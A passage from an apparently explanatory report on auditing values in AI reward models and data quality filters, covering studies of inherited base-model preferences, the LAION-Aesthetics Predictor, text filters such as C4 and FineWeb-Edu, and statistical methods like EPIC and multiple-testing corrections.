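The strongest evidence comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons, settings and Bradley-Terry penalty for both. One pair of models trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset. Others trained on 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 comparisons from the Unified Feedback dataset. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and scored the tokens in its vocabulary as answers to the question about the greatest thing ever.

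In the Skywork runs, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved copy, narrowed over the first four, and then stayed roughly constant for the rest of the 9,578 steps. As the models moved towards each other, "choice" rose and "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model, while "families" rose and "decision" fell in the Llama-based model. The data evidently contained some information about these words, but not enough to make the models agree.

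The choice of dataset made little difference to the final gap, but the amount of data mattered more. It took about 100,000 comparisons to reduce the gap substantially. More data also meant more training, because every run went through its data twice, and the largest run had about eight times as many steps as the smallest. The extra steps alone probably don't explain the improvement, since the Skywork gap stopped narrowing before training was half finished.

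The 100,000 figure doesn't carry over to other base models. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B favoured communion words even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap didn't narrow during the Skywork run, and it remained after 106,000 comparisons from Unified Feedback. Yet the Qwen-based model's top answers after Skywork training included "Create", "Learning" and a fragment of "merchantability", which have little to do with relationships. A model's typical ranking of a list of words can give a very different picture from its top answers, so an auditor should report both.

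The published "love" and "freedom" pair still showed a striking gap after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Its developer used a method designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved the base model's values. Christian and colleagues say only a more targeted experiment could separate the effect of the method from that of the base model.

The researchers acknowledge other limits. One-word answers restrict the questions an auditor can ask, although longer answers found by search in their 2025 study followed similar patterns. They examined few base models and trained reward models only on small ones. Agency and communion are only two of many values, and removing differences on all of them might take far more data.

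The researchers trained each combination of base model and dataset only once, so there is no estimate of how much the gap would vary between runs. They also used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Training the whole model might erase more of what the reward model inherits from its base model.

### Why so many comparisons change so little

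Christian and colleagues don't report how many of their comparisons set agency against communion. If few did, the 100,000 figure reflects the content of those datasets as much as the persistence of the base model's preference, and a few thousand well-chosen pairs might have a larger effect.

Evidence from policies supports this possibility. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) tracked the stances of Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through training, using 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion. Training on example answers had a large early effect that depended on the examples. Training a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the neutral share of its answers on immigration by 38 percentage points. Training it on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the neutral share by 1 point and the share in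 favour of immigration by 15.

Preference training on a standard dataset then changed the models less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the chosen and rejected responses taking nearly the same stances. When they built pairs with clearly different stances, preference training did shift the models' answers. The standard data could still have a large effect, as when training with SimPO raised support for action on climate change by 27 points.

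Many developers build reward models on instruction-tuned models, as Christian and colleagues did. Such a reward model could inherit a stance from the example answers used in instruction tuning as well as from pretraining. An auditor should therefore test both the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of the base model. If a preference appears only in the instruction-tuned version, it came from instruction tuning, and a developer might avoid it by starting from the pretrained version.

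### How far the intended values reach the reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied how much of what a preference dataset should teach reaches the reward model. They compared two reward models from the OpenAssistant project, each with 435 million parameters. The earlier model was trained on three datasets about answering questions, summarising and following instructions. The later one was trained on those three and HH-RLHF. If nothing else changed between the two releases, differences in their scores came from HH-RLHF.

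*SEAL* used GPT-4 Turbo to label both texts in each of 160,800 HH-RLHF pairs for 19 features. Two were "target" features that the dataset's creators wanted to teach, helpfulness and harmlessness. The other 17, including eloquence and positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a model might learn by accident. The paper defines three measures.

Feature imprint is the number of points that a feature adds to a response's score when the other features stay the same. Revel and colleagues estimated it with a regression:

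r(t) = α + β₁f₁(t) + β₂f₂(t) + … + error

Here r(t) is the score of text t, each f is 1 if the text has the feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each β is that feature's imprint. The constant α differs from pair to pair, so the regression compares only texts with the same prompt. The imprint of harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier model to 2.09 in the later one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a harmless response would beat an otherwise similar harmful one 30% of the time before HH-RLHF and 89% afterwards. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. The two models' scores covered similar ranges, so a change of scale can't explain these shifts.

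Alignment resistance, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the rejected response higher, fell from 43% to 26%. The next table divides the pairs by whether each model's ranking matched the annotator's.

| Earlier model | Later model | Share of pairs | GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | Agreed | 26% | 74% |
| Agreed | Agreed | 48% | 86% |
| Disagreed | Disagreed | 18% | 34% |
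| Agreed | Disagreed | 8% | 47% |

The last two rows make up the 26%. In the paper's abstract, this figure refers to pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with the annotators, but the calculation in the body covers the whole dataset.

"Resistance" is a misleading name if many of the labels are mistaken or arbitrary. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs, so the percentages in the last column can only refer to the remaining pairs. When both reward models disagreed with the annotator, GPT-4 Turbo usually did too. Revel and colleagues conclude that noisy labels and near-identical responses are partly responsible for the resistance.

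The method for deriving GPT-4 Turbo's preference also creates some of the disagreement. It puts helpfulness first whenever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, but the annotators of one part of HH-RLHF were judging harmlessness. In that part, an annotator who correctly chose a safe refusal over a helpful but dangerous answer would count as disagreeing with GPT-4 Turbo.

Another explanation, which Revel and colleagues suggest, is that the reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may have learned similar notions of helpfulness and harmlessness from similar pretraining data. They couldn't test this without access to that data. Training reward models on HH-RLHF from several different base models would be a partial test. If the reward models all disagreed with the human labels on the same pairs, the labels would be the likelier cause. If the pairs changed with the base model, the base models would be.

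Alignment robustness measures whether the reward model still agrees with annotators after a change of style that should not matter. The researchers had the language model Mistral 7B reword 1% of the pairs while keeping their meaning. Agreement fell from 74% to 71%. Only changes in sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the model switched to the wrong response rose by 13% when the chosen response became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected response became more positive. These effects are small, since a 13% rise in the odds turns a 10% risk into about 11%.

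The sensitivity to a positive tone is also the least secure result, with much weaker support than the rise in the imprint of harmlessness. In the paper's preprint, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) had two other language models label a sample of the texts. These models' harmlessness labels largely matched those of GPT-4 Turbo, but their sentiment and eloquence labels were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with its labels.

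Both reward models in *SEAL* were built on DeBERTa, so the paper can't show what the base model contributed. Christian and colleagues never reversed or replaced the labels, so their runs can't show what a given set of labels contributed. An auditor who wants to compare the two sources has to vary both the base model and the labels.

### Separating the two sources

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases, explains how to test whether a bias comes from pretraining or from the finetuning data. The researcher trains two base models on each of two datasets. A bias comes from the data if it changes with the dataset, and from pretraining if it changes with the base model. A mixed result means the sources interact.

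Suppose an auditor trains four reward models and measures how often each prefers "fetus" to "unborn child" in matched pairs. The results are invented.

| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 80% | 65% |
| Base model B | 60% | 45% |

The auditor finds the effect of the base model by holding the data fixed and reading down a column. Changing from base model A to B lowers the figure by 20 points with either dataset. Reading across a row shows the effect of the data with the base model held fixed, and changing datasets lowers the figure by 15 points. Replacing only the base model or only the dataset would therefore leave part of the preference in place.

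If base model B preferred "fetus" 20% of the time after training on dataset 2, changing the base model would shift the preference by 20 points with one dataset and 45 with the other, so the auditor couldn't assign a fixed share of the preference to each source. Each combination is also worth training several times with different random seeds. If runs that differ only in their seed vary by 10 points, a single 15-point difference between combinations is weak evidence.

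*Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used this crossed design on policies. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on HH-RLHF and on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset that emphasises truthfulness and following instructions. Each model then chose what to say about, for example, a friend's bad cake. The researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each model put on giving information and how much on the friend's feelings.

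Training on UltraFeedback led both base models to put more weight on information than training on HH-RLHF did. But Qwen put more weight on it than Llama after training on either dataset, and the difference persisted to the end. In half of the runs, the rewards came from ArmoRM, which is built on Llama 3 and trained on parts of both datasets, so those runs don't cleanly separate the influence of the base model from that of the preference data. Summing up a base model in one word can also mislead, since Qwen-based reward models favour communion words, yet these Qwen policies were blunter about the cake than the Llama policies.

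Comparing checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, shows when a preference appeared. If reward models built on different base models differ widely at first and then converge, that suggests they inherited the difference from the base models. A preference that is absent at first and grows during training suggests an origin in the preference data. A new reward model's final layer usually starts with random weights, so its scores before training are meaningless, and the auditor should use the base model's word probabilities as the starting point instead.

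Few outside auditors can afford to train four reward models, and many developers don't release checkpoints. Auditors can still look for pairs of published reward models that share a dataset or a base model, and measure the log-probabilities of any base model with open weights. If the base model gives "fetus" a higher probability than "unborn child" in the same sentences, the developer can try another base model or collect preference pairs that differ only in this wording. If it doesn't, the preference labels are the better place to look first.

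## Auditing quality filters for images and text

A base model's tendencies come partly from its training data, and developers rarely train on everything they collect. They first apply a quality filter, a rule or model that decides which texts or images are good enough to train on. Auditors can run most published filters on items they choose, and developers sometimes leave public records of how they built their filters. In *The Algorithmic Gaze*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of evidence to audit the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training images for the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

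### From an image to a score of 6.5

LAION, a non-profit group that publishes open datasets, collected links to 5.86 billion captioned images from the web. Its founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built a predictor to estimate how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" OpenAI's CLIP model first converts an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. The predictor's score is a weighted sum of those numbers, like the last step of a typical reward model for language, so CLIP is in effect the predictor's base model. The caption doesn't affect the score.

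Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, offered the 2.37 billion images with English captions in six overlapping subsets, including these four:

| Minimum score | Images kept | Share of English-captioned images |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 1.2 billion | 51% |
| 5 | 600 million | 25% |
| 6 | 12 million | 0.5% |
| 6.5 | 625,000 | 0.03% |

Taylor and colleagues examined the 6.5 threshold because computer vision researchers often treat images scoring above it as high quality. Researchers use these images to fine-tune image generators and build new datasets, and one study of attacks on image generators measured aesthetic quality as the share of outputs scoring above 6.5. But the first Stable Diffusion model used the subset with a minimum score of 5, so the audit's findings at 6.5 apply better to the later uses than to Stable Diffusion's training. Only one image in 3,800 passes the 6.5 threshold, so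 a small difference in average score between two kinds of image can produce a large difference in how often they pass.

### Which captions pass more often than chance

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures whether two things occur together more often than they would by chance. For a word in a caption and a score of at least 6.5, it is

PMI = log₂ [ P(word and 6.5+) / ( P(word) × P(6.5+) ) ]

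The fraction is the pass rate of images whose captions contain the word, divided by the pass rate of all images. About 0.052% of the 1.2 billion images that score at least 4.5 also score at least 6.5. In an invented example, 10 million captions mention a lighthouse, so about 5,200 of those images would pass at the average rate. If 10,400 pass, the ratio is 2 and the PMI is 1. If 2,600 pass, the PMI is −1.

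Images whose captions mention women passed more often than average, and images whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. Pass rates were also higher for captions that mention Hindus, Buddhists or Christians, and lower for captions that mention Jews or Muslims. Taylor and colleagues do not state the base of the logarithm in their pointwise mutual information (PMI) scores, so the size of these differences is hard to interpret. A PMI of −1 means 50% of the average pass rate in base 2, but 37% with natural logarithms.

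They connect the result for women with the "male gaze" of Western art, which has often depicted women to please male viewers. Another possible cause is the mix of websites the images came from. Shops and stock photo agencies supply many of the images scoring above 4.5, while sites for independent artists and photographers are more common above 6.5. If "men" appears mostly in captions for shoes and jackets and "woman" in captions for portraits, the words' PMI would differ even if the predictor scored portraits of men and women equally. An auditor could test this by comparing captions from the same website or by scoring matched portraits of men and women.

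Captions are also an incomplete guide to who is in a picture. Captions that mention Asian or African communities did better than those that mention Europeans, but Taylor and colleagues point out that people often leave whiteness unstated. The comparison also includes only images that had already scored 4.5, so it can't show who the predictor excluded at that stage.

### Museum objects and paintings

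Taylor and colleagues tested the predictor on art from many cultures by running it on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, and only 177 scored 6.5 or higher.

| Department | Images | Median score | Scored 6.5 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| European paintings | 2,289 | 5.7 | 35 |
| Photographs | 6,685 | 5.4 | 15 |
| Asian art | 30,597 | 4.9 | 60 |
| Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 4.7 | 0 |
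| Medieval art | 6,887 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Egyptian art | 13,269 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Islamic art | 13,054 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Greek and Roman art | 30,011 | 4.3 | 0 |

At the museum's overall rate, the Egyptian and Islamic departments would each have had about nine images above the threshold, so chance is unlikely to explain why neither had any. Taylor and colleagues describe the result as an "imperial gaze" that judges art by white, Western taste, but they acknowledge that the predictor may simply favour flat, figurative pictures over photographs of objects.

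The table supports that second explanation more than their discussion suggests. Greek and Roman art, which is central to the Western tradition, has the lowest median, and medieval art has no image above 6.5 either. Nearly all of the 177 images are paintings, prints or photographs. Two Japanese printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the 177.

European sculpture and decorative arts would be a useful comparison, because the department holds Western objects that are not flat. But its row in the paper exactly repeats the figures for modern and contemporary art, including the count of 865 images. The repeated row is probably a copying error, since the listed departments add up to about 37,000 images fewer than the stated total. A better test would compare similar kinds of object from different cultures, such as Persian miniatures with European watercolours and Islamic ceramics with Greek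 vases. Whatever causes the low scores, a developer who applies the 6.5 threshold will remove almost every photograph of an Egyptian statue.

The second art collection, WikiArt, has 81,444 images, mostly Western pictures from the mid-1800s to the mid-1900s, so flatness can explain much less of the variation in its scores. The predictor gave a score of 6.5 or more to 5.9% of realist works, 4.9% of impressionist works and 0.5% of cubist works. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached that threshold, and only one of 762 works by Picasso did.

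Cityscapes had the highest pass rate of any genre, 11.7%, but two painters may account for most of that. The predictor scored 208 of 214 works by Edouard Cortès and 168 of 170 by Antoine Blanchard at 6.5 or higher. Both painters are known for French street scenes. If WikiArt lists all of these works as cityscapes, the pass rate for the remaining cityscapes is 3.9%, about the same as for landscapes.

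Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor could more accurately be called a measure of photorealism. That would explain why realist art scores higher than abstract art, but not why impressionist paintings and Japanese woodblock prints score highly, or why only 0.2% of the museum's photographs passed. A preference for recognisable scenes and people fits all of these results better.

### Who supplied the scores

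To find out where the preference came from, Taylor and colleagues studied the announcement, the code, the datasets and a ten-minute video in which Schuhmann explains how he made the predictor. They found the unlisted video by searching LAION's public chat server. The predictor was trained on three sets of ratings.

| Dataset | Images | Average ratings per image | Who rated them |
|---|---|---|---|
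| AVA | 255,530 | 210 | Members of an English-language photography contest site |
| Simulacra Aesthetic Captions | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| LAION-Logos | 26,730 | 1.5 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4% of the ratings in the second dataset. According to the dataset's documentation, the raters probably lived mostly in the United States and Europe, and their taste was likely to lean towards fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. All the images in the dataset are AI-generated.

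The three datasets also don't measure the same thing. The AI enthusiasts rated each image by itself, whereas contest members judged how well a photograph suited a theme, such as skyscapes. Photographs on unpleasant themes like fear tended to get lower scores, so the predictor may have learned to give frightening images low scores even when they are well made. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement, which the AVA researchers found was greatest for unconventional photographs.

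Schuhmann made several decisions by his own visual judgement. Other versions of the predictor had slightly lower errors, but he chose a linear one because its ranking of LAION's images looked best "in our subjective view". For a similar reason, he used each dataset once in training.

His announcement gives no reason for the 6.5 threshold, the strictest among the subsets he released. For the first version of the predictor, trained on 4,000 ratings, LAION justified a threshold of 5 by looking at sample images. But a minimum score of 5 kept 43% of English-captioned images under that version and 25% under the second, so the justification doesn't apply to the subset that Stable Diffusion used.

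Contest voters and volunteers supplied nearly all the information about which images people like, so the predictor reflects more than the taste of one man, contrary to what Taylor and colleagues say. Schuhmann's choices also mattered. The study doesn't show how much each dataset contributed, but an auditor could train a separate predictor on each of the three and score the museum's images with all of them. The effect of CLIP is easier to check. In *Collaboration Between LAION and the Stable Horde*, Thoukydidis and hlky describe a predictor trained on the same ratings with a different CLIP model, so an auditor could score the museum's images with both predictors and compare the results.

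Knowing the raters' backgrounds may not be enough to predict whose taste a score will match. In *Correct for Whom?*, Goree, Khoo and Crandall (2023) had 165 people choose between photographs from another aesthetics dataset. The dataset's average scores predicted between 29% and 58% of a person's answers, and did worse than random guessing for 12 people. Demographic differences did not generally explain whose choices the scores matched. So although the contest site's membership is a reason to suspect a narrow taste, an auditor still has to test whose preferences the scores match.

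### Optimising images for a higher score

A filter can only choose among existing images. Developers also use reward models for images to improve a generator's output, and Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, tested what happens to the people in the pictures. An image generator G turns a prompt p and a pattern of random noise ε into a picture. The researchers kept three generators unchanged and adjusted only the noise, over 100 steps, to maximise

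R( G(ε, p), p )

where R is the reward model's score. As a control, they used a score based only on the amount of fine detail in the picture.

The first set of prompts described people in ordinary situations, such as a woman eating a pizza. A separate classifier judged whether each picture contained sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Optimising for PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices of people using an image generator, raised the share of pictures with such content by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The amount of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. Optimising for the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor produced a similar gap with one of the three generators.

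In the second experiment, the researchers searched for noise that made a prompt such as "photo of a doctor" produce a person of a particular race and gender. They then optimised that noise and classified the person again. The last three figures in the table are the shares of Asian, Black and Latino people whom the classifier labelled White afterwards, each averaged from the paper's results for that group.

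| Score maximised | Labelled White after optimisation |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89% |
| ImageReward | 76% |
| CLIP | 36% |
| PickScore | 21% |
| LAION-Aesthetics Predictor | 20% |
| Control (fine detail) | 20% |

Some drift would occur with any score, because the generators tend to revert to the kinds of people they produce most often. The control measures this baseline drift, and the drift under HPS and ImageReward far exceeds it, while the drift under the aesthetics predictor does not. The aesthetics predictor also changed the apparent race of 36% of the White people, so an auditor could not infer from its use in LAION's filter that the filter favours White faces.

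Magid and colleagues found a likely cause by scoring images that differed mainly in the race or gender of the person. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest even when the prompt was unflattering, such as "dishonest". Reward models also gave higher scores to images in which the person's gender matched that of most US workers in the occupation. A model can learn such a pattern from typical pictures without any annotator preferring it.

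The exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern. The classifier assigned race by comparing each generated face with photographs of people who had stated their own race, and a change in lighting or style could affect the match. The researchers also weighted the reward models differently in the optimisation, using the method's default settings, so HPS may have had a larger effect than PickScore partly because it had a stronger influence on the noise.

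Taylor and colleagues recommend replacing a single aesthetic score with descriptive measures, such as one for photorealism, so that developers can say which style they want. Some newer filters partly do this. *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025) describes one that learned from GPT-4V's scores on four measures of quality, although a later filter merged them into a single scale from 0 to 10. Even with separate scores, someone has to choose each threshold.

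### Blocklists and early text filters

Early text filters used simpler rules. C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models, excluded every page that contained a word on a blocklist of supposedly offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found in 2021 that the list removed a disproportionate amount of African American Language. In 2022, Gururangan and colleagues applied a filter like GPT-3's to American school newspapers and found that it favoured those from wealthier and more educated areas.

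*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) measured the blocklist's effect again in an audit of 12 text collections. The blocklist reduced C4 from about 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%. The number of documents that a classifier labelled as African American Language fell from 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%.

These figures depend on a weak classifier. Three native speakers checked a sample and found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts that the classifier had given a 50% to 60% probability of being in the dialect, but in only 23% of those it had given more than 90%. Many of the texts without these features were lists of search terms and artists' names. The blocklist may have removed a good deal of spam along with people's ordinary writing.

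Deas and colleagues also report that more than a quarter of the African American Language texts in C4 may be inappropriate for a language model to generate. Their annotators barely agreed on which texts these were (kappa = 0.19), and agreed no more than chance on which texts were stereotypical. Even native speakers with training in linguistics would filter the same texts differently, so a developer who picks one of them to set the rule is making a value judgement.

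### What current text filters keep

Current open collections combine simple rules with learned classifiers. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), FineWeb, a collection of 15 trillion tokens, leaves out websites on a blocklist of adult content, text that was probably not English, and text that broke rules about repetition, punctuation and short lines. For a stricter version, FineWeb-Edu, the language model Llama 3 70B rated sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a smaller classifier learned to reproduce the ratings. A threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens, or 36% of FineWeb, and a threshold of 3 keeps 1.3 trillion, or 9%.

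The other widely used filter, DCLM, uses a classifier trained to distinguish examples of instructions and answers from ordinary web pages, and keeps the pages that most resemble the examples. "Quality" in this collection therefore means something like a helpful reply, whereas in the other it means something like a lesson.

Several developers can rely on the same definition of quality. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, lists both FineWeb-Edu and a version of DCLM filtered with the same educational classifier among its English training data. *Fanar* (2025) reused FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt for its Arabic models and kept about 20% of its data, using a classifier that was about 70% accurate. An auditor who counts these filters as independent judgements about good text would overstate how widely developers agree.

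Deas and colleagues found African American Language in 0.03% of FineWeb's documents and 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, roughly a thirtyfold drop. They expected FineWeb-Edu's figure to be low because it is designed to favour educational pages over everyday writing. But most of the 16 filters they tested were also more likely to keep White Mainstream English than African American Language, especially when the texts came from social media or song lyrics. A developer can reasonably leave song lyrics out of an educational dataset, but that choice is harder to defend if the dataset makes up most of a general chatbot's training data.

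The educational score also rewards a style of writing. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a text in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to get it into the training data. To test this on a contested subject, an auditor could take a woman's account of her abortion from a forum and rewrite it as an encyclopedia entry with the same facts. If only the second version passes, the filter removes first-person accounts for their style and not for what they teach. A hateful page in an encyclopedic tone might also pass because of its style. This weakens an assumption in *Apertus*, whose developers did not apply their toxicity filter to the educational collections because they considered them already filtered.

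### The case for filtering

Developers filter web data because much of it is advertising, repetition and text written for search engines. *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, links factual errors and poor grammar in training data to false claims and less coherent answers from the trained model. It also reports that small, carefully chosen collections can rival much larger noisy ones. But it cites research in which low or moderate noise did not harm step-by-step reasoning, so stricter filtering is not always better.

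*SmolLM2* (2025) compared the two filtered collections by training test models on 350 billion tokens from each. The models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored higher on tests of school and academic knowledge, while those trained on DCLM scored higher on tests of common sense. A mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM came close to the better collection on most tests. The choice of filter therefore depends on what the developer wants the model to be good at.

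A quality classifier can improve a model without recognising good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that these classifiers help mainly by discarding bad text, and that the text they keep does not closely resemble the examples of high-quality text. One classifier associated quality with short text. This suggests that developers could get much of the benefit from a looser threshold that removes obvious junk but excludes fewer unusual, well-written pages. That should be tested, since the best threshold also depends on how much computing power the developer has.

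Some of the measured improvement may also come from leaked test questions. *Gaperon* (2025), a paper on a family of French and English models, hid benchmark questions among ordinary documents and ranked everything with four filters. DCLM's classifier put the questions near the top. If a developer keeps only the best 5% of documents and every leaked question is among them, the questions become 20 times as common in the training data. Gaperon's own classifier had little of this effect, so a filter can avoid it. To find out how much of a filter's benefit is real, a developer could train models with and without the filter and test them on questions written after the web pages were collected.

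## Checking whether an audit is right and whether its finding reaches the trained model

An auditor who reports that a reward model scores "fetus" above "unborn child" may have measured a quirk of the test rather than a preference of the model. Even if the preference is real, it may not affect what the trained policy writes. Knowing first what preference data can determine helps an auditor catch either mistake.

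### What comparisons leave open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) explain in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well, and that even unlimited comparisons can't distinguish them. They call such a reward partially identifiable. The ambiguity is harmless if all the candidates lead to the same result in the developer's application, so an auditor has to know what the scores are for.

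The next table shows two invented reward models trained on comparisons between balanced answers and refusals. None of the comparisons included an answer that takes a side.

| Prompt | Response | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is abortion wrong? | Gives both sides | 2 | 7 |
| | Declines to answer | 1 | 6 |
| | Takes a side (never compared) | 0 | 9 |
| Is euthanasia wrong? | Gives both sides | 3 | 2 |
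| | Declines to answer | 0 | −1 |

Both models predict that 73% of people prefer the balanced answer about abortion and 95% prefer the balanced answer about euthanasia. Their scores for the compared responses differ only by a constant for each prompt, +5 for abortion and −1 for euthanasia. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding such a constant also leaves the ideal policy unchanged.

The constant does matter if the developer compares scores across prompts, for example to select training data. A developer who keeps the two highest-scoring of the four compared responses will keep both balanced answers if they use Model 1's scores. If they use Model 2's scores, they will keep both abortion responses, the balanced answer and the refusal, and nothing about euthanasia.

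In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) tested how data filtering changes when the constant a reward model adds to every score for a prompt is removed. They used HelpSteer, a dataset whose annotators rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. From each reward model score, they subtracted the model's average score for the other responses to the same prompt, which leaves the rankings within each prompt unchanged. They then kept the top 30% of all responses. For each of six open reward models, these responses were 0.07 to 0.33 points less helpful than those selected by the original scores. The constants therefore contained useful information in these models, although Bradley-Terry training does not determine them. An auditor should ask whether the developer also uses the scores to filter data and, if so, check which subjects remain after filtering.

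The gap is more serious for the answer that takes a side. Scores of 0 and 9 for that answer fit the data equally well, but a policy trained on Model 2 would learn to take sides. Skalse and colleagues point out that when a reward is used in situations very different from those it was learned in, the values it assigns depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies. For a reward model, these include whatever it inherited from the base model.

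The size of a gap between two responses is less certain than its direction. Developers can recover the size only because annotators disagree. If all 100 annotators had preferred the balanced answer, the labels would show that it ranked higher but not by how much. According to Skalse and colleagues, recovering the size also depends heavily on the assumed pattern of human error.

### Comparing two reward models with EPIC

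Training a policy on a reward and watching what the policy does can miss errors in the reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The policy goes to A, as it should. If A later becomes unavailable, the policy goes to C, the outcome the user likes least.

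Their alternative, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), compares two rewards directly. It first removes differences that could not change the best policy, and then calculates the correlation ρ between the corrected rewards over a sample of situations. The distance is

√((1 − ρ) / 2)

The EPIC distance is 0 for rewards that agree perfectly, 0.71 for unrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones. EPIC was designed for tasks with many steps, such as navigation. For single chatbot responses, the natural equivalent of EPIC's first step is to subtract each prompt's average score.

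On the four compared responses in the table, the two models' raw scores have a correlation of 0.35 and a distance of 0.57. After the subtraction, the distance is 0. If the auditor adds the answer that takes a side, which nobody compared, the distance rises to 0.58, so including a single response can change whether the models look identical or nearly unrelated.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance between two rewards limits how much the best policy for one can lose under the other, provided the sample covers what both policies do. No sample can cover everything a chatbot might write, and training pushes a policy towards unusual text. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC's correction evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values are inaccurate.

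EPIC's guarantee covers only optimal policies, and *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) shows theoretically that EPIC gives no guarantee about the worst case as the paper defines it. The paper's own family of distances does give one, but an auditor who uses it has to know how actions change the environment.

For an audit of values, EPIC has three further drawbacks:

- It ignores scale. Multiplying every score by ten leaves the distance at 0, but it has the same effect on the ideal policy as cutting the drift penalty β to a tenth.
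- It averages over subjects. If two models agree perfectly except on 1% of pairs, where their preferences are equally strong and opposite, the distance is only 0.1. Those pairs could include every question about abortion, so an auditor should calculate the distance for each subject separately.
- It needs something to compare with. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, recommends such distances particularly for datasets with a known true reward, which no contested moral question has.

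When there is no true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping reward models by distance. They reason that a large group is more likely to be right because several methods reached a similar result. That inference is weak for values, since ten reward models built on the same base model may agree because they inherited the same preference.

### Testing many features and reporting a few

Suppose an auditor tests 100 features, none of which affects annotators' choices, at the usual 5% significance level. On average, five features will look significant. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one does is over 99%. A report that describes only the significant features will make these false positives look like discoveries.

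The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 100 features would have to pass at 0.05%. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski use it to adjust the intervals for their main training experiment. The correction is strict, so an auditor with little data will miss real but modest effects.

Held-out data are often a better safeguard. The auditor looks for features in one half of the dataset and tests only the promising ones in the other half. On average, 0.25 of the five false features would pass again at the 5% level. The second half also gives a fairer estimate of each effect, because the effects that looked large in the first half were partly due to chance, as with the rules for AlpacaEval that did much worse on new pairs. The auditor should split the data by annotator or prompt instead of by row. Otherwise, one person's habits could produce the same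 false result in both halves.

An auditor can also shuffle the labels and run the whole analysis again. Any features the method reports on the shuffled labels are false positives, and the auditor can use their number to roughly estimate how many of the original findings are false.

Shuffling tests whether a method makes false discoveries. To test whether it also misses real values, an auditor can plant a known value and check that the method finds it. Such tests have recovered authority words from an altered Gemma model and synthetic rules from preference data, but both planted signals were strong. To claim that a dataset has no preference about abortion, an auditor should plant the weakest preference that would matter and show that the method finds it.

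Training adds variation. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski retrained a small reward model with the same configuration, the copies ordered 15% to 19% of response pairs differently. Two reward models that disagree on 17% of pairs might therefore differ no more than two copies of the same model.

### Prompts that produce the result

The tests of how GPT-4o values lives and how reward models judge everyday morality showed that an auditor who uses only one prompt can end up reporting a property of that prompt rather than of the model.

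Modrzejewski and Radzikowski score each response under its own prompt, three paraphrases, a generic instruction and several wrong prompts. In the wording test, if "fetus" scores higher than "unborn child" under all the paraphrases, the result doesn't depend on one phrasing of the prompt. If the gap is the same under a wrong prompt, such as a request for a pasta recipe, the model is probably scoring the word itself rather than how well it suits an answer about abortion.

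The auditor should choose the prompt wordings before seeing any scores and report the results for all of them. Trying ten prompts and publishing only the most striking result is another form of multiple testing.

### The values of the judge

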